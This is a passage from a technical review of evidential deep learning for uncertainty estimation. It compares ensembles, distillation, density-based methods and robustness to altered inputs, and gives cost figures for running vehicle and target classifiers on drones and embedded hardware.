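Part of the problem arises with very small training sets. Suppose ten networks have learned almost nothing, and each gives tank, truck and car a probability of about one third. Their predictions match, so mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is near zero. With more data, the networks may start to assign higher probabilities to different classes, which increases the disagreement. An engineer who relied on disagreement alone would conclude that the networks trained on less data had learned more.

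The test counts any decrease, however small, so the evidential network's 92% on CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks. Khot and colleagues report that evidential uncertainty stayed constant as they enlarged their two-class training set. This is useful support for the theory, because Shen and colleagues had left the original 2018 method out of their sample-size tests. Yoon and Kim trained the 2018 method on 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and found no consistent trend.

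Both approaches almost always failed the requirement about network size, but this requirement is more debatable. Fellaji and colleagues illustrate it with Bayesian linear regression, where the epistemic variance is proportional to the number of parameters, but they acknowledge that there is no similarly simple result for neural networks. If larger networks give more similar predictions after retraining on fresh samples, lower uncertainty would match the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues and correctly describe how much the predictions vary, even if it violates the requirement.

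### Making ensemble members disagree

To fix both failures, Fellaji and colleagues propose training each member of an ensemble to slightly favour a different class. For every real label, a member effectively receives an extra 0.05 of a label for the class it favours. With little data, this makes the members disagree. These ensembles met both requirements in at least 96% of steps on all three datasets. They also detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10 (average AUROC 0.742 versus 0.691), but did slightly worse on handwritten digits.

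However, this method has the same flaw that Bengs and colleagues identified in evidential networks. The extra labels accumulate as fast as the real ones, so more data never outweigh them. Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$. With unlimited data, the member that favours class $c$ gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k + 0.05\,\mathbf{1}[k=c]}{1.05}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=c]$ is 1 for the favoured class and 0 for the others. For a perfectly clear image of a tank, the member that favours tanks outputs a tank probability of 1, while the member that favours trucks outputs 0.952. With ten classes and one member for each, mutual information for a clear image approaches about 0.10 and never reaches zero. Uncertainty can therefore fall at every step in an experiment and still level off at an amount that the designer chose.

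Ensembles also fail to reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The deep ensemble was among the methods whose scores for the two were strongly correlated in Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet tests. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Adding more epistemic uncertainty to the dataset did not reduce the correlations much. An ensemble may rank unfamiliar inputs better than an evidential network, but this does not show that disagreement among its members measures only epistemic uncertainty.

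### Deliberately altered inputs

A network usually withstands random noise better than a change chosen to mislead it. Such a change can be too small for a person to notice and still make the network output the wrong class. It can also target the uncertainty score, which matters if a system uses the score to decide when to ask a person.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested networks that predict Dirichlet distributions on manipulated inputs. With standard training, the networks' uncertainty scores did not reliably indicate which answers were correct or detect inputs altered to cause a wrong classification.

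The study also showed that manipulating inputs can produce high confidence on unfamiliar ones and low confidence on familiar ones. In the first case, the vehicle classifier might call a combine harvester a tank without raising an alarm. In the second, it might withhold its answers on many clear images of tanks and send them to a human operator. Even if every classification were right, the system would be useless because the operator could not check that many images in time.

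An altered input could scale all of an evidential network's Dirichlet parameters by the same factor, which would change its vacuity but not its class probabilities. A system that only checks whether the predicted class is stable would miss this change. The standard evidential losses reward particular values at the training inputs, but no term in them limits how quickly the total concentration changes between similar inputs.

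*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* also examined certifiable robustness, a mathematical guarantee that covers every change to the input up to a given size. This is stronger than passing tests against known manipulations, because an opponent might find one that wasn't tested. But a guarantee for small pixel changes does not automatically cover larger physical changes, such as a net or an object placed on a vehicle.

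*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* then tried defensive training, which trains the network on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. One version used inputs altered to change the predicted class, another used inputs altered to change the uncertainty, and a third used random noise. The study describes these as first approaches to making the networks more robust. It examines their effects on both familiar and unfamiliar data, which is necessary because a network can learn to keep its score stable for altered familiar inputs without learning to do so for altered unfamiliar ones.

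These findings do not show that an ensemble would be safer. An attacker has to affect several networks to mislead an ensemble, but networks trained on the same data often make similar mistakes, and one altered input can fool many of them. A useful comparison would alter inputs to mislead each system specifically, including its uncertainty score. Using only inputs altered to mislead a single evidential network would give the ensemble an unfair advantage.

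## Can the method be repaired without giving up the single pass?

Distillation and density methods can both make an evidential network's uncertainty fall as training data accumulate. They still need only one run of the classifier per image, but distillation may require a hundred extra networks during training, and density methods add a density estimate that can be larger than the classifier. Other recent methods change only the predicted distribution or the loss. They may improve benchmark scores, but they still learn from one label at a time, so the original objection applies to them.

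### Learning from disagreement

Distillation creates the samples of probability vectors that ordinary labels cannot provide. An engineer first trains several ordinary networks, called teachers, and runs each of them on every training image. For one thermal smudge, the teachers might return tank probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. The engineer then trains a single evidential network, the student, to output a Dirichlet distribution that makes the teachers' $M$ probability vectors as likely as possible. For each image, the student minimises

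$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(p^{(j)} \mid \alpha\big)$$

The loss contains no λ, because the teachers' disagreement determines the spread. With two classes, suppose the teachers' tank probabilities have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance has a total concentration of

$$S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

If the mean is 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a total concentration of 99, and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives about 5.

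Distillation methods differ in how they make teachers disagree. Ensemble distribution distillation, from Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, uses a deep ensemble whose members differ in their initial weights and in the random order of training. Self-distribution distillation, from Fathullah and Gales, uses one teacher and adds random dropout, so each run gives a slightly different answer. Bootstrap distillation, from Shen and colleagues, trains each teacher on a different random 80% of the training images.

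Shen and colleagues compared all three, using 100 teachers for the ensemble and bootstrap versions and 100 runs of the dropout teacher. They also softened the teachers' probabilities at the start of distillation by dividing their pre-softmax outputs by a temperature that fell from 5 to 1. At a temperature of 5, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, so the student doesn't have to start by fitting vectors crowded into one corner of the triangle.

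### Results for the students

The table compares the students with evidential networks that learn directly from labels. The detection columns show the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets, using differential entropy as the score. The other columns show results for selective classification on CIFAR-100, using the highest class probability as the score. The last column is again based on the assumption that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

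| Method | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | AUROC for mistakes | Estimated error rate after withholding 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.941 | 0.679 | 54.3% | 0.826 | 36% |
| 2018 method | 0.931 | 0.665 | 62.9% | 0.849 | 26% |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.914 | 0.675 | 55.9% | 0.861 | 33% |
| Posterior network | 0.927 | 0.704 | 58.0% | 0.826 | 32% |
| Self-distribution distillation | 0.911 | 0.505 | 61.0% | 0.844 | 28% |
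| Ensemble distribution distillation | 0.936 | 0.809 | 65.0% | 0.853 | 23% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.945 | 0.812 | 65.4% | 0.857 | 23% |

On CIFAR-10, distillation made almost no difference to detection. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble and bootstrap students were about 0.11 ahead of the best method without distillation. The lead was smaller when the score was mutual information, which is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble student then averaged 0.757 and the bootstrap student 0.732, compared with 0.706 for the best other method. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, the bootstrap student's mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.534.

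Fisher-EDL had the highest AUROC for flagging mistakes, but it also made many more of them. If every model withheld the same share of its answers, the two best student models would give far fewer wrong answers than Fisher-EDL.

Higher accuracy may explain some of the students' success at detection, since teachers trained with an ordinary loss can pass on better image features. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the self-distribution student was more accurate than Belief Matching but no better than guessing at detection on CIFAR-100. Dropout in a single network apparently didn't produce useful disagreement there.

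None of these networks is very accurate on CIFAR-100, where the standard softmax classifier in Pandey and colleagues' comparison reached about 75%. Shen and colleagues compressed each CIFAR-100 image to 12 features, which may have lowered accuracy. Stronger networks might give different results.

For bootstrap distillation, Shen and colleagues trained 100 teachers plus a student. They also tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 teachers, and found that more teachers improved detection, especially on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because more teachers give a more accurate estimate of how much their predictions vary. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 35% with five teachers and about 7% with a hundred.

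### Does the student's uncertainty fall with data?

Shen and colleagues trained bootstrap students on CIFAR-10 samples of increasing size. The students' mutual information fell steadily as the samples grew, while that of the other evidential methods stayed almost constant. This is the best evidence that distillation fixes the problem with the standard loss. They also write that the uncertainty eventually vanishes, but results from a few sample sizes cannot establish that, and they leave a full theoretical analysis for future work.

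The result may not carry over to ensemble distribution distillation. In Fellaji and colleagues' tests, the disagreement within an ordinary ensemble often rose as the CIFAR-10 training set grew. A student trained to reproduce this disagreement would reproduce the increase too.

Bootstrap distillation can also get the amount of uncertainty wrong. For the coin with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, suppose each teacher predicts the proportion of heads in the tosses it receives. The last column gives the total concentration that matches the spread of the teachers' predictions.

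| What each teacher receives | Standard deviation of predictions | Total concentration |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample of 1,000 tosses | 0.0145 | 999 |
| A random 80% of the same 1,000 tosses | 0.0072 | 3,995 |
| A random 50% of the same 1,000 tosses | 0.0145 | 998 |
| All 1,000 tosses, with different initial weights | 0 | infinite |

When each teacher is trained on a random 80% of the data, the training sets overlap so much that the teachers' predictions differ only half as much as they would with fresh samples. The student's predictions then have the certainty that four times as much data would justify. Subsets of 50% would give the right spread for estimating a coin's probability of heads, but neural networks trained on only half the data might be less accurate.

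For neural networks, random variation in training adds disagreement that is absent from the coin example, so the error may be smaller. But the designer still influences the reported uncertainty by choosing the subset size. This choice is less damaging than the choice of λ, because for any fixed percentage the coin's uncertainty still falls with more tosses.

### When the student meets a harvester

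The teachers might disagree strongly about an image of a combine harvester, but the student is trained to match them only on the images used for distillation. If those images all show tanks, trucks and cars, the student has to generalise from the teachers' disagreement on them, and its output for the harvester is as unconstrained as that of any other evidential network.

A student distilled from an ordinary ensemble may have little disagreement to learn from, because large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly and so may agree on nearly all of them. Bootstrap distillation has an advantage because each image is missing from the training data of about 20 of the 100 teachers. From those 20, the student can learn how networks respond to a familiar kind of image that they haven't seen. Even so, the bootstrap and ensemble students were almost equally good at detection on CIFAR-100.

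In the detection results, the students usually rank unfamiliar images as more uncertain, at least when the score is differential entropy. Shen and colleagues do not report the teachers' own scores, so the results don't show whether the students reproduce the teachers' disagreement on those images. A direct test would run the teachers and the student on images from a new location and compare the spread of the teachers' predictions with the spread of the student's distribution for each image.

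Distillation can also use unlabelled images, which training on labels can't, because the teachers can produce probability vectors for any image. An engineer could therefore include unlabelled recordings from other places or sensors, and the student would learn how the teachers respond to some unfamiliar inputs. This could help only if the recordings resembled the inputs the system later receives and the teachers disagreed about them.

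### Posterior networks

Density methods use a different source of information: how many training examples lie near the input. A posterior network first reduces an image to a few features $z$. It then estimates, separately for each class, how densely the training features of that class lie around $z$. With $N_k$ training examples of class $k$ and an estimated density $q(z \mid k)$, the Dirichlet parameters are

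$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, q(z \mid k)$$

The density comes from a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping the total probability at one. A density with a fixed total cannot be high everywhere, so evidence has to become small far from the training features. Density methods assigned high uncertainty to the empty regions of the three-cluster toy problem on which Belief Matching had failed.

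The uncertainty of posterior networks stayed almost constant in Shen and colleagues' sample-size tests, despite the multiplier $N_k$. The network can cancel the multiplier because it learns the features and the density together, and density depends on the scale of the features. With six features, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, making every feature ten times larger divides the density by a million without changing any image or label.

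Posterior networks also did no better than Belief Matching at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, and only slightly better on CIFAR-100. The natural posterior network, which uses a single density for all classes and had 16 features, did much worse on CIFAR-10. Its average AUROC was 0.63 with differential entropy and 0.20 with mutual information, which usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

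Shen and colleagues conclude that density models may not perform well even with a moderate number of features. The natural posterior network's results fit that conclusion, but Shen and colleagues' main demonstration does not. It was the two-feature example of feature collapse, where a better density estimate would not have helped.

Results for posterior networks also vary greatly between studies. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting house numbers, Shen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 using mutual information, while Carlotti and colleagues report 0.776 with a different architecture.

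### Replacing λ with a local count

Carlotti and colleagues estimate the density separately, so that the evidential loss cannot change it. They observe that λ acts like an imaginary sample size of 1/λ for every input. Their method, density-informed pseudo-counts, replaces this sample size with an estimate of the number of training examples near that input.

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, with density $d(x)$ around an input $x$. A small neighbourhood of $x$ should then contain a number of examples proportional to $n\,d(x)$. If the probability of class $k$ there is $p_k(x)$, about $n\,d(x)\,p_k(x)$ of them should have that label. Carlotti and colleagues use this product as the evidence:

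$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\,d(x)\,p_k(x), \qquad S = K + n\,d(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the same quantity that a posterior network computes, if both methods measure density in the same space. The practical difference is that this method gets $p_k$ from an ordinary classifier and $d$ from a separate model. The classifier could even be a random forest, which isn't trained with gradients.

If the density estimate stays above zero as $n$ grows, the evidence grows without limit and the uncertainty vanishes. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution then concentrates on the true class probabilities, assuming that both estimates converge to the correct values. The formula therefore meets the requirement that standard evidential losses fail to meet. It can also treat a common truck differently from a rare one, which is impossible with a single λ.

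However, $n\,d(x)$ becomes a count only when someone chooses the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a classifier uses only vehicle length, and its 1,000 training examples are spread evenly between 5 and 10 metres. The density is 0.2 per metre, which gives 200 units of evidence. If length is measured in centimetres, the density is 0.002 per centimetre and the evidence is 2. With three classes, changing the unit raises vacuity from 0.015 to 0.60.

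### Standardised densities

In practice, Carlotti and colleagues avoid extremely small densities by standardising the logarithm of the density. They subtract its training-set average and divide by its standard deviation, then convert the result to evidence. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 40,000 training images. The table shows the formula's output after this step for ten classes and an image to which the ordinary classifier assigns a probability of 0.99.

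| Log density compared with the training average | Evidence | Vacuity | Final probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40,000 | 0.00025 | 0.99 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 270 | 0.036 | 0.96 |
| 10 standard deviations below | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 15 standard deviations below | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

This is sensible for detection. A harvester with very unusual features would get nearly equal class probabilities, even if the classifier were confident that it was a tank. But the evidence for an average image equals the size of the training set, as if all 40,000 labels belonged to that image.

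Standardising also shrinks the difference in evidence between common and rare inputs. The CIFAR-10 density model uses 640 features, so if they followed a bell curve, the standard deviation of the log density would be about 18. A truck with 500 times as many similar training images as another would receive only about 1.4 times as much evidence. The standardised density still ranks inputs by familiarity, but it no longer approximates the number of similar training images.

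Carlotti and colleagues tested how much the scale matters by multiplying all the evidence by numbers from 0.1 to 10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and detection stayed the same. Overconfidence, measured by the squared distance from even class probabilities, rose from 0.213 to 0.419 on CIFAR-100 photographs and from 0.060 to 0.199 on house numbers. The scale therefore affects confidence much as 1/λ does, although the density still creates differences between inputs.

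In another test, removing the multiplier $n$ from the formula barely changed the ranking of inputs but made the class probabilities for familiar images far too even. This confirms what the formula implies, but it doesn't test whether the method estimates the right uncertainty after training on smaller samples. The multiplier also counts every image as new information, so ten nearly identical frames from one video would increase the evidence as much as ten separate encounters with a vehicle.

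### How well density-informed pseudo-counts work

On CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues' single classifier detected unfamiliar images about as well as a five-member ensemble with the same architecture, and was less overconfident about them. Its overconfidence score was 0.325 for CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.111 for house numbers, compared with 0.522 and 0.420 for the ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate, at 96.1% versus 95.0%. On the stellar spectra, the ensemble had the better AUROC and was slightly less overconfident.

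Comparisons with other density methods are harder to interpret. The posterior network in this study had a different architecture and only 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it probably had worse features as well as a different way to compute evidence.

Detection depended entirely on the density estimate. Without it, the AUROC fell to about 0.50 for both CIFAR-100 photographs and house numbers. Carlotti and colleagues also added random noise to the standardised log density. A standard deviation of 2 lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs from 0.901 to 0.873, and a standard deviation of 5 lowered it to 0.800. This suggests that modest random errors do little harm, but the experiment did not test systematic errors, such as assigning a high density to every harvester because its features resemble a tank's.

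Although these methods run the classifier only once, the density estimate adds computation. On CIFAR-10, the estimate uses one bell curve per class over the 640 features the classifier already computes, which adds only modest work. For handwritten digits, Carlotti and colleagues estimated density directly from the pixels. The layer sizes they list imply a flow with at least 200 million weights, about 300 times as many as the classifier has. The resulting AUROC of 0.9997 for Japanese characters is therefore weak evidence of what a small single network can do.

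### A more flexible distribution

Yoon and Kim start from a different weakness, which is that a Dirichlet distribution cannot represent some patterns of uncertainty. Their 2025 method, flexible evidential learning, predicts a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha + \tau e_k)$$

The network outputs the usual parameters $\alpha$, a weight $\pi_k$ for each class, and an amount $\tau$ of extra evidence. The vector $e_k$ adds that evidence to class $k$ only. For a thermal smudge, weights of one half each for tank and truck, with $\alpha = (1, 1, 1)$ and $\tau = 20$, give one peak near the tank corner and another near the truck corner.

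The two peaks mean that the image almost certainly shows one vehicle or the other, but which one is uncertain. A single peak halfway between the corners means that images like this one show a tank half the time. One label per image cannot distinguish these cases, just as one flip cannot distinguish a fair coin from one with two identical sides. The mixture can therefore represent a useful distinction that the network does not learn from ordinary training data.

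The training loss removes λ and the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\big[\|y - p\|^2\big] + \|y - \pi\|^2$$

Here $Q$ is the predicted mixture and $y$ is the label written as a vector. As in the 2018 method, the expected squared error includes the variance of $Q$, so spread increases the loss. The second term affects only the weights $\pi$, so it does not preserve the spread. For a fair coin with equal weights and $\tau = 1$, the average loss is 1.0455 for $\alpha = (5, 5)$ and 1.0005 for $\alpha = (500, 500)$. At any sample size, the loss keeps falling as both parameters grow, so the exact optimum has no epistemic uncertainty, as with an evidential loss without a regularizer.

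Real networks may not reach that optimum. Yoon and Kim use spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly the network's layers can amplify their inputs, and they explain that this also restrains $\alpha$. They report that epistemic uncertainty decreases with more data. That would be an improvement over the 2018 method, but the minimum of the loss cannot explain it. It might come from the limits on the network, or from longer training, since a larger dataset means more updates per epoch and gives $\alpha$ more time to grow.

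The paper opens by comparing clean digits, deliberately ambiguous digits and images of clothing. Both kinds of digits appear in training. The 2018 method's scores for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped heavily, while the new method's scores separated all three groups, with ambiguous digits in the middle. This result is useful for detection and matches the order that Yoon and Kim consider ideal. But ambiguity alone should not raise epistemic uncertainty. If the network was trained on many similar ambiguous digits, its remaining uncertainty about them should be mostly aleatoric.

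### Losses that improve training

Pandey and colleagues' 2025 method addresses the problem that images with zero evidence provide no training signal. This happens because the function that converts raw outputs into evidence can become very flat where the evidence is near zero. With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the slope is about 0.001 when the evidence is 0.001.

They prove that an exponential function gives stronger gradients at low evidence than the alternatives. When the evidence is very close to zero, however, the advantage over softplus is tiny, because both slopes nearly equal the evidence itself. They therefore also add a loss term that encourages evidence for the correct class, so that training can move these images out of the flat region.

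This should help on datasets such as CIFAR-100, where the original method learned poorly. It isn't meant to answer the critics, since Pandey and colleagues describe their study of training as "orthogonal" to research on whether evidential uncertainty is reliable. The new term still scores one label at a time, so it doesn't make the optimal uncertainty depend on the number of examples. It also encourages evidence for each correct label regardless of how many similar images support that label.

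Tuning λ based on performance has the same limitation. According to Carlotti and colleagues, R-EDL, a 2024 method, adjusts the regularization setting to perform well on validation data, such as by achieving a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They accept that this improves results but argue that it does not solve the theoretical problem. A Bayesian derivation does not solve it either, since their own derivation from variational inference ends with the same fixed total concentration.

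## What does a single pass save on an embedded computer?

Running one network instead of a five-network ensemble saves roughly four-fifths of the computing time and energy, and measurements on small devices are close to that. But an ordinary classifier also needs only one pass, so the saving doesn't depend on the evidential output. Several other methods need only slightly more computation than one network, and some classifiers intended for these devices are so small that an ensemble would probably fit on a cheap board.

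### Memory, time, energy and heat

The computer in a drone, a munition or an unattended ground sensor needs enough memory for the network's weights and the intermediate values it calculates for the current image. It has to finish processing each image before the result is out of date. It usually runs on a battery, and nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which escapes slowly from a small sealed housing. Many processors slow down when they get hot, so a network that runs fast enough at first may be too slow after ten minutes.

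Suppose a vehicle classifier has 5 million 8-bit weights and takes 20 ms per image on a computer that draws 5 watts while running.

| | One network | Five networks, run in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 5 MB | 25 MB |
| Time per image | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| Highest frame rate | 50 per second | 10 per second |
| Energy per image | 0.1 J | 0.5 J |
| Average power at 10 images per second | 1 W | 5 W |

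A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 0.4 metres between images at the higher frame rate and 2 metres at the lower one.

The most important limit depends on the device. For a munition that flies for a few minutes, the delay is probably a problem but the extra energy is not. If a sensor has to last for months on one battery, five times the energy use may be too much, even if the delay is acceptable. On a drone with rotors, the motors usually draw far more than 5 watts, so delay and heat are likely to matter more than the battery.

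Memory may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. A single network with 32-bit weights would take 20 MB, so switching to 8 bits frees most of the space that the other four networks need.

### Measurements on microcontrollers

*UR2M* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compared an evidential network with an ensemble of five ordinary networks on two microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers that cost a few dollars. The networks recognised spoken keywords, activities from sound in the ear, and abnormal heartbeats. The journal version, *A cascade framework for on-device uncertainty-aware event detection on microcontrollers* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), added a dataset of wrist movements. It reports the same memory and latency figures as the first paper, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

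Their evidential network has a shallow, a medium and a deep stage, each with its own output. It stops at the first stage where vacuity is below a threshold, so easy inputs take less computation. These are the results for the STM32F446ZE, a $3 chip with 128 KB of working memory and 512 KB of permanent storage. The middle column is calculated from the reported ratios.

| | Ensemble of five | Evidential, all stages | Evidential, fastest setting |
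|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 75 KB | 49 KB | 49 KB |
| Permanent storage | 280 KB | 142 KB | 142 KB |
| Time per input | 717 ms | about 157 ms | 83 ms |
| Energy per input | 116 mJ | about 26 mJ | 14 mJ |

The evidential network was about 4.6 times as fast as the ensemble when all its stages ran, close to the fivefold speedup expected from running one network instead of five. Early exits raised the speedup to 8.6 times, but only at the loosest threshold, where every input apparently stops at the shallow stage. On the in-ear sounds, that stage was 83% accurate, compared with 91% for the full network.

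The ensemble needed only 1.5 times the working memory because its members ran one at a time and reused the same space. Its four extra networks added 138 KB of storage, or about 35 KB each. The remaining 107 KB or so must be mostly software that every version needs. The ensemble therefore fit in memory even on this chip.

The energy saving is also smaller for the whole sensor than for the network alone. Recording one second of sound took 81 mJ on the same chip, and preparing it for keyword recognition took another 6 mJ. Adding these to the network's energy gives about 204 mJ per second for the ensemble, 113 mJ for the full evidential network and 101 mJ for the fastest setting. The total falls by about half, and early exits contribute little of that. These totals may count some of the chip's basic power use twice, but a sensor that listens all the time still needs energy to record and prepare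 sound, whichever network it runs.

An ordinary network run once per input would save nearly as much. Running one ordinary classifier on five slightly altered copies of each input needed 48 KB of working memory, compared with 49 KB for the evidential network. With one run instead of five, the ordinary classifier would take about a fifth of the time. The evidential output replaces the softmax with a ReLU, a few additions and a division, which take negligible computation compared with the rest of the network.

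The evidential network was about as accurate as the ensemble on the wrist movements (92.5% versus 92.4%), and its class probabilities were sometimes slightly better. But the main uncertainty tests evaluated those probabilities, not vacuity. The evidence that vacuity rises on damaged signals comes from a handful of altered recordings of one chewing sound.

Vacuity is a questionable basis for early exits here. Both versions use it to decide when to stop, but the main loss in the 2026 version depends only on the ratio between the two Beta parameters, so it doesn't determine vacuity. The 2024 version adds an entropy penalty that affects vacuity. Jia and colleagues argue that vacuity is a more reliable trigger than ordinary confidence but report no comparison between the two.

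### Frame rates for object detection

*Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) compared four versions of YOLO11n, a small network that finds and classifies objects in images. The unmodified version used one minus its highest class probability as uncertainty. The evidential version had an extra branch that predicts the amount of evidence. The ensemble version had three classification heads (the parts of the network that output class scores), which shared all other layers. The last version ran one head 15 times with random dropout.

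Hofstätter trained the networks on street scenes in mostly clear weather and tested them on four other driving datasets, including scenes with artificial fog and rain. The AUROC below is for separating correct from incorrect detections, averaged over the four datasets. The speeds are for a server processor without a graphics card.

| Version | Images per second | Time per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
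| Unmodified | 21.0 | 47.7 ms | 0.901 |
| Evidential branch | 19.0 | 52.6 ms | 0.897 |
| Three heads | 16.2 | 61.9 ms | 0.827 |
| One head, 15 runs | 6.8 | 147.7 ms | 0.824 |

Each extra sample from the last part of the network added 7.1 ms, about 15% of the original time. The two extra heads added 14.2 ms in total, and the 14 extra runs with dropout added 100 ms. Three complete networks would take about 143 ms per image, more than twice as long as three heads.

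The evidential version was about 10% slower than the unmodified one because it had an extra branch, which the 2018 method doesn't need. Part of the difference could be measurement error. On a graphics card, the unmodified network processed 552 rainy images per second after training on one dataset and 718 after training on another, although the two trained networks do nearly the same computation.

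The extra branch also didn't improve the uncertainty score, probably because the score still depended heavily on ordinary confidence. The branch predicts one number $g$ per object, and with $c_k$ for the ordinary score of class $k$, vacuity for the network's 80 classes is

$$u = \frac{80}{80 + g\sum_{k=1}^{80} c_k}$$

If $g$ were the same for every object, vacuity would rank objects by the sum of their ordinary class scores. For objects with only one plausible class, this is almost the same as ranking them by confidence.

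The poor results for the three heads are less convincing, because Hofstätter scored them differently. YOLO11n gives each class a separate probability, and these can all be low. The heads' uncertainty was the entropy after a softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the raw output is −3 for "car" and −12 for each of the other 79 classes. The unmodified network gives "car" a probability of 5%, so its uncertainty is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. After a softmax, the probability is 99% and the entropy is close to zero. The heads might have done much better with the unmodified network's score.

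Hofstätter acknowledges that the tests included no new classes and covered only a narrow range of hardware. The relative computing requirements are probably more useful to a drone designer than the frame rates.

Evidential training can also reduce accuracy. Earlier in the same project, adding evidential classification to a different detector significantly reduced its precision, according to netidee's *Evidential Deep Learning Tested on the Single-Shot Detector* (2025). netidee's *Current State and Next Steps* (2025) attributes such losses to a combination of the detector's design, the training routine and the uncertainty method.

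### A radar classifier small enough for an ensemble

For some tasks, a military device has room for more than one network. *Fast and Accurate System for Onboard Target Recognition* (Jacinto, Véstias and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that classify armoured vehicles and other targets from raw radar echoes, without first turning the echoes into an image. One network, for radar angles close to those in training, had about 50,000 weights, took up 0.2 MB and was 99.9% accurate. Another, for a much steeper angle, had about 200,000 weights, took up 0.8 MB and was 98.9% accurate.

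On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, the networks took 1.5 and 1.8 ms and drew at most 5.5 watts. Five copies of the larger one would need about 4 MB and 9 ms, so an ensemble looks practical at these sizes. However, Jacinto and colleagues did not test an ensemble or any other uncertainty method, and they timed batches of 32 samples, so the delay for one sample may differ.

On the Khadas VIM3, a similar board, the same networks took about 22 ms, 12 to 14 times as long. The choice of board therefore affected running time more than the number of networks would. An engineer who measures one network on one board can't assume that an ensemble is too slow on another.

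These networks are unusually small partly because their task is easy. The dataset contains isolated targets near the centre of each recording, and finding vehicles in a cluttered scene would probably take a much larger network.

### Other ways to add uncertainty cheaply

Distance-based methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Jia, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aligned Epistemic Uncertainty for Onboard UAV Trajectory Prediction*, tested one on drone path prediction. They criticise earlier studies for comparing single-run and multi-run predictors without accounting for the difference in computation, so they count runs, arithmetic operations and processing time.

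Their method fits a mixture of bell curves to the network's features and converts low density into high predicted variance. This added about 8.5% to the processing time of a single run, making it about 4.6 times as fast as an ensemble of five (5 divided by 1.085). In a simulated scenario with fast manoeuvres and long outages, it scored 0.92 on their safety measure, compared with 0.45 for the ensemble. This result is encouraging for distance-based methods, but it comes from a single scenario, and they estimated the processing time on a substitute processor.

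The memory cost depends on how the method models the features. With 640 features and ten classes, as in Carlotti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, a full covariance matrix for each class would take about 16 MB at 32 bits per number, three times the memory of the illustrative network. One matrix shared by all classes would take 1.6 MB.

Last-layer Bayesian methods treat only the output layer's weights as uncertain and keep the rest of the network fixed. For 640 features and ten classes, a full covariance matrix of the 6,400 output weights would take about 164 MB. Sharing one 640-by-640 matrix across all classes reduces this to 1.6 MB and adds about 400,000 multiplications per image. However, these methods would fail under feature collapse, as density methods do.

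Another option is to run one network on every image and the other four only when the first is in doubt. If a fraction $f$ of images is doubtful, the average time in the illustrative example is

$$20 + 80f \text{ ms}$$

The average time per image is 28 ms if 10% of images are doubtful, but 84 ms if fog makes 80% of them doubtful. A doubtful image always takes 100 ms, and all five networks still have to be in memory or load quickly. The ensemble also can't correct the first network's high-confidence errors, because it doesn't run on those images. The early exits on microcontrollers are similar, but spend the extra time on deeper layers of the same network.

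The next table applies these memory and time requirements to the illustrative network under three assumptions: each extra head takes 0.5 MB and 15% of the original time, the distance-based and last-layer methods use one shared matrix, and the distance-based method adds 8.5% to the time.

| Method | Memory | Average time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 5 MB | 20 ms | 50 |
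| Evidential output layer | 5 MB | 20 ms | 50 |
| Last-layer Bayesian | 6.6 MB | just over 20 ms | almost 50 |
| Distance-based | 6.6 MB | 21.7 ms | 46 |
| Three heads on shared layers | 6 MB | 26 ms | 38 |
| Five networks, on 10% of images | 25 MB | 28 ms | 36 |
| Five networks, on every image | 25 MB | 100 ms | 10 |

A student distilled from an ensemble belongs in the second row because it needs the extra networks only during training. Several methods add less than a third to the time, so an engineer who can't run an ensemble can still choose among them.

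### What 8-bit arithmetic might do to the score

Compressing a network to 8 bits makes it smaller and often faster, but limits each stored value to 256 levels. Jia and colleagues found that this compression lowered accuracy by at most 1% for every method they tested. They left its effect on the quality of the uncertainty estimates to future work.

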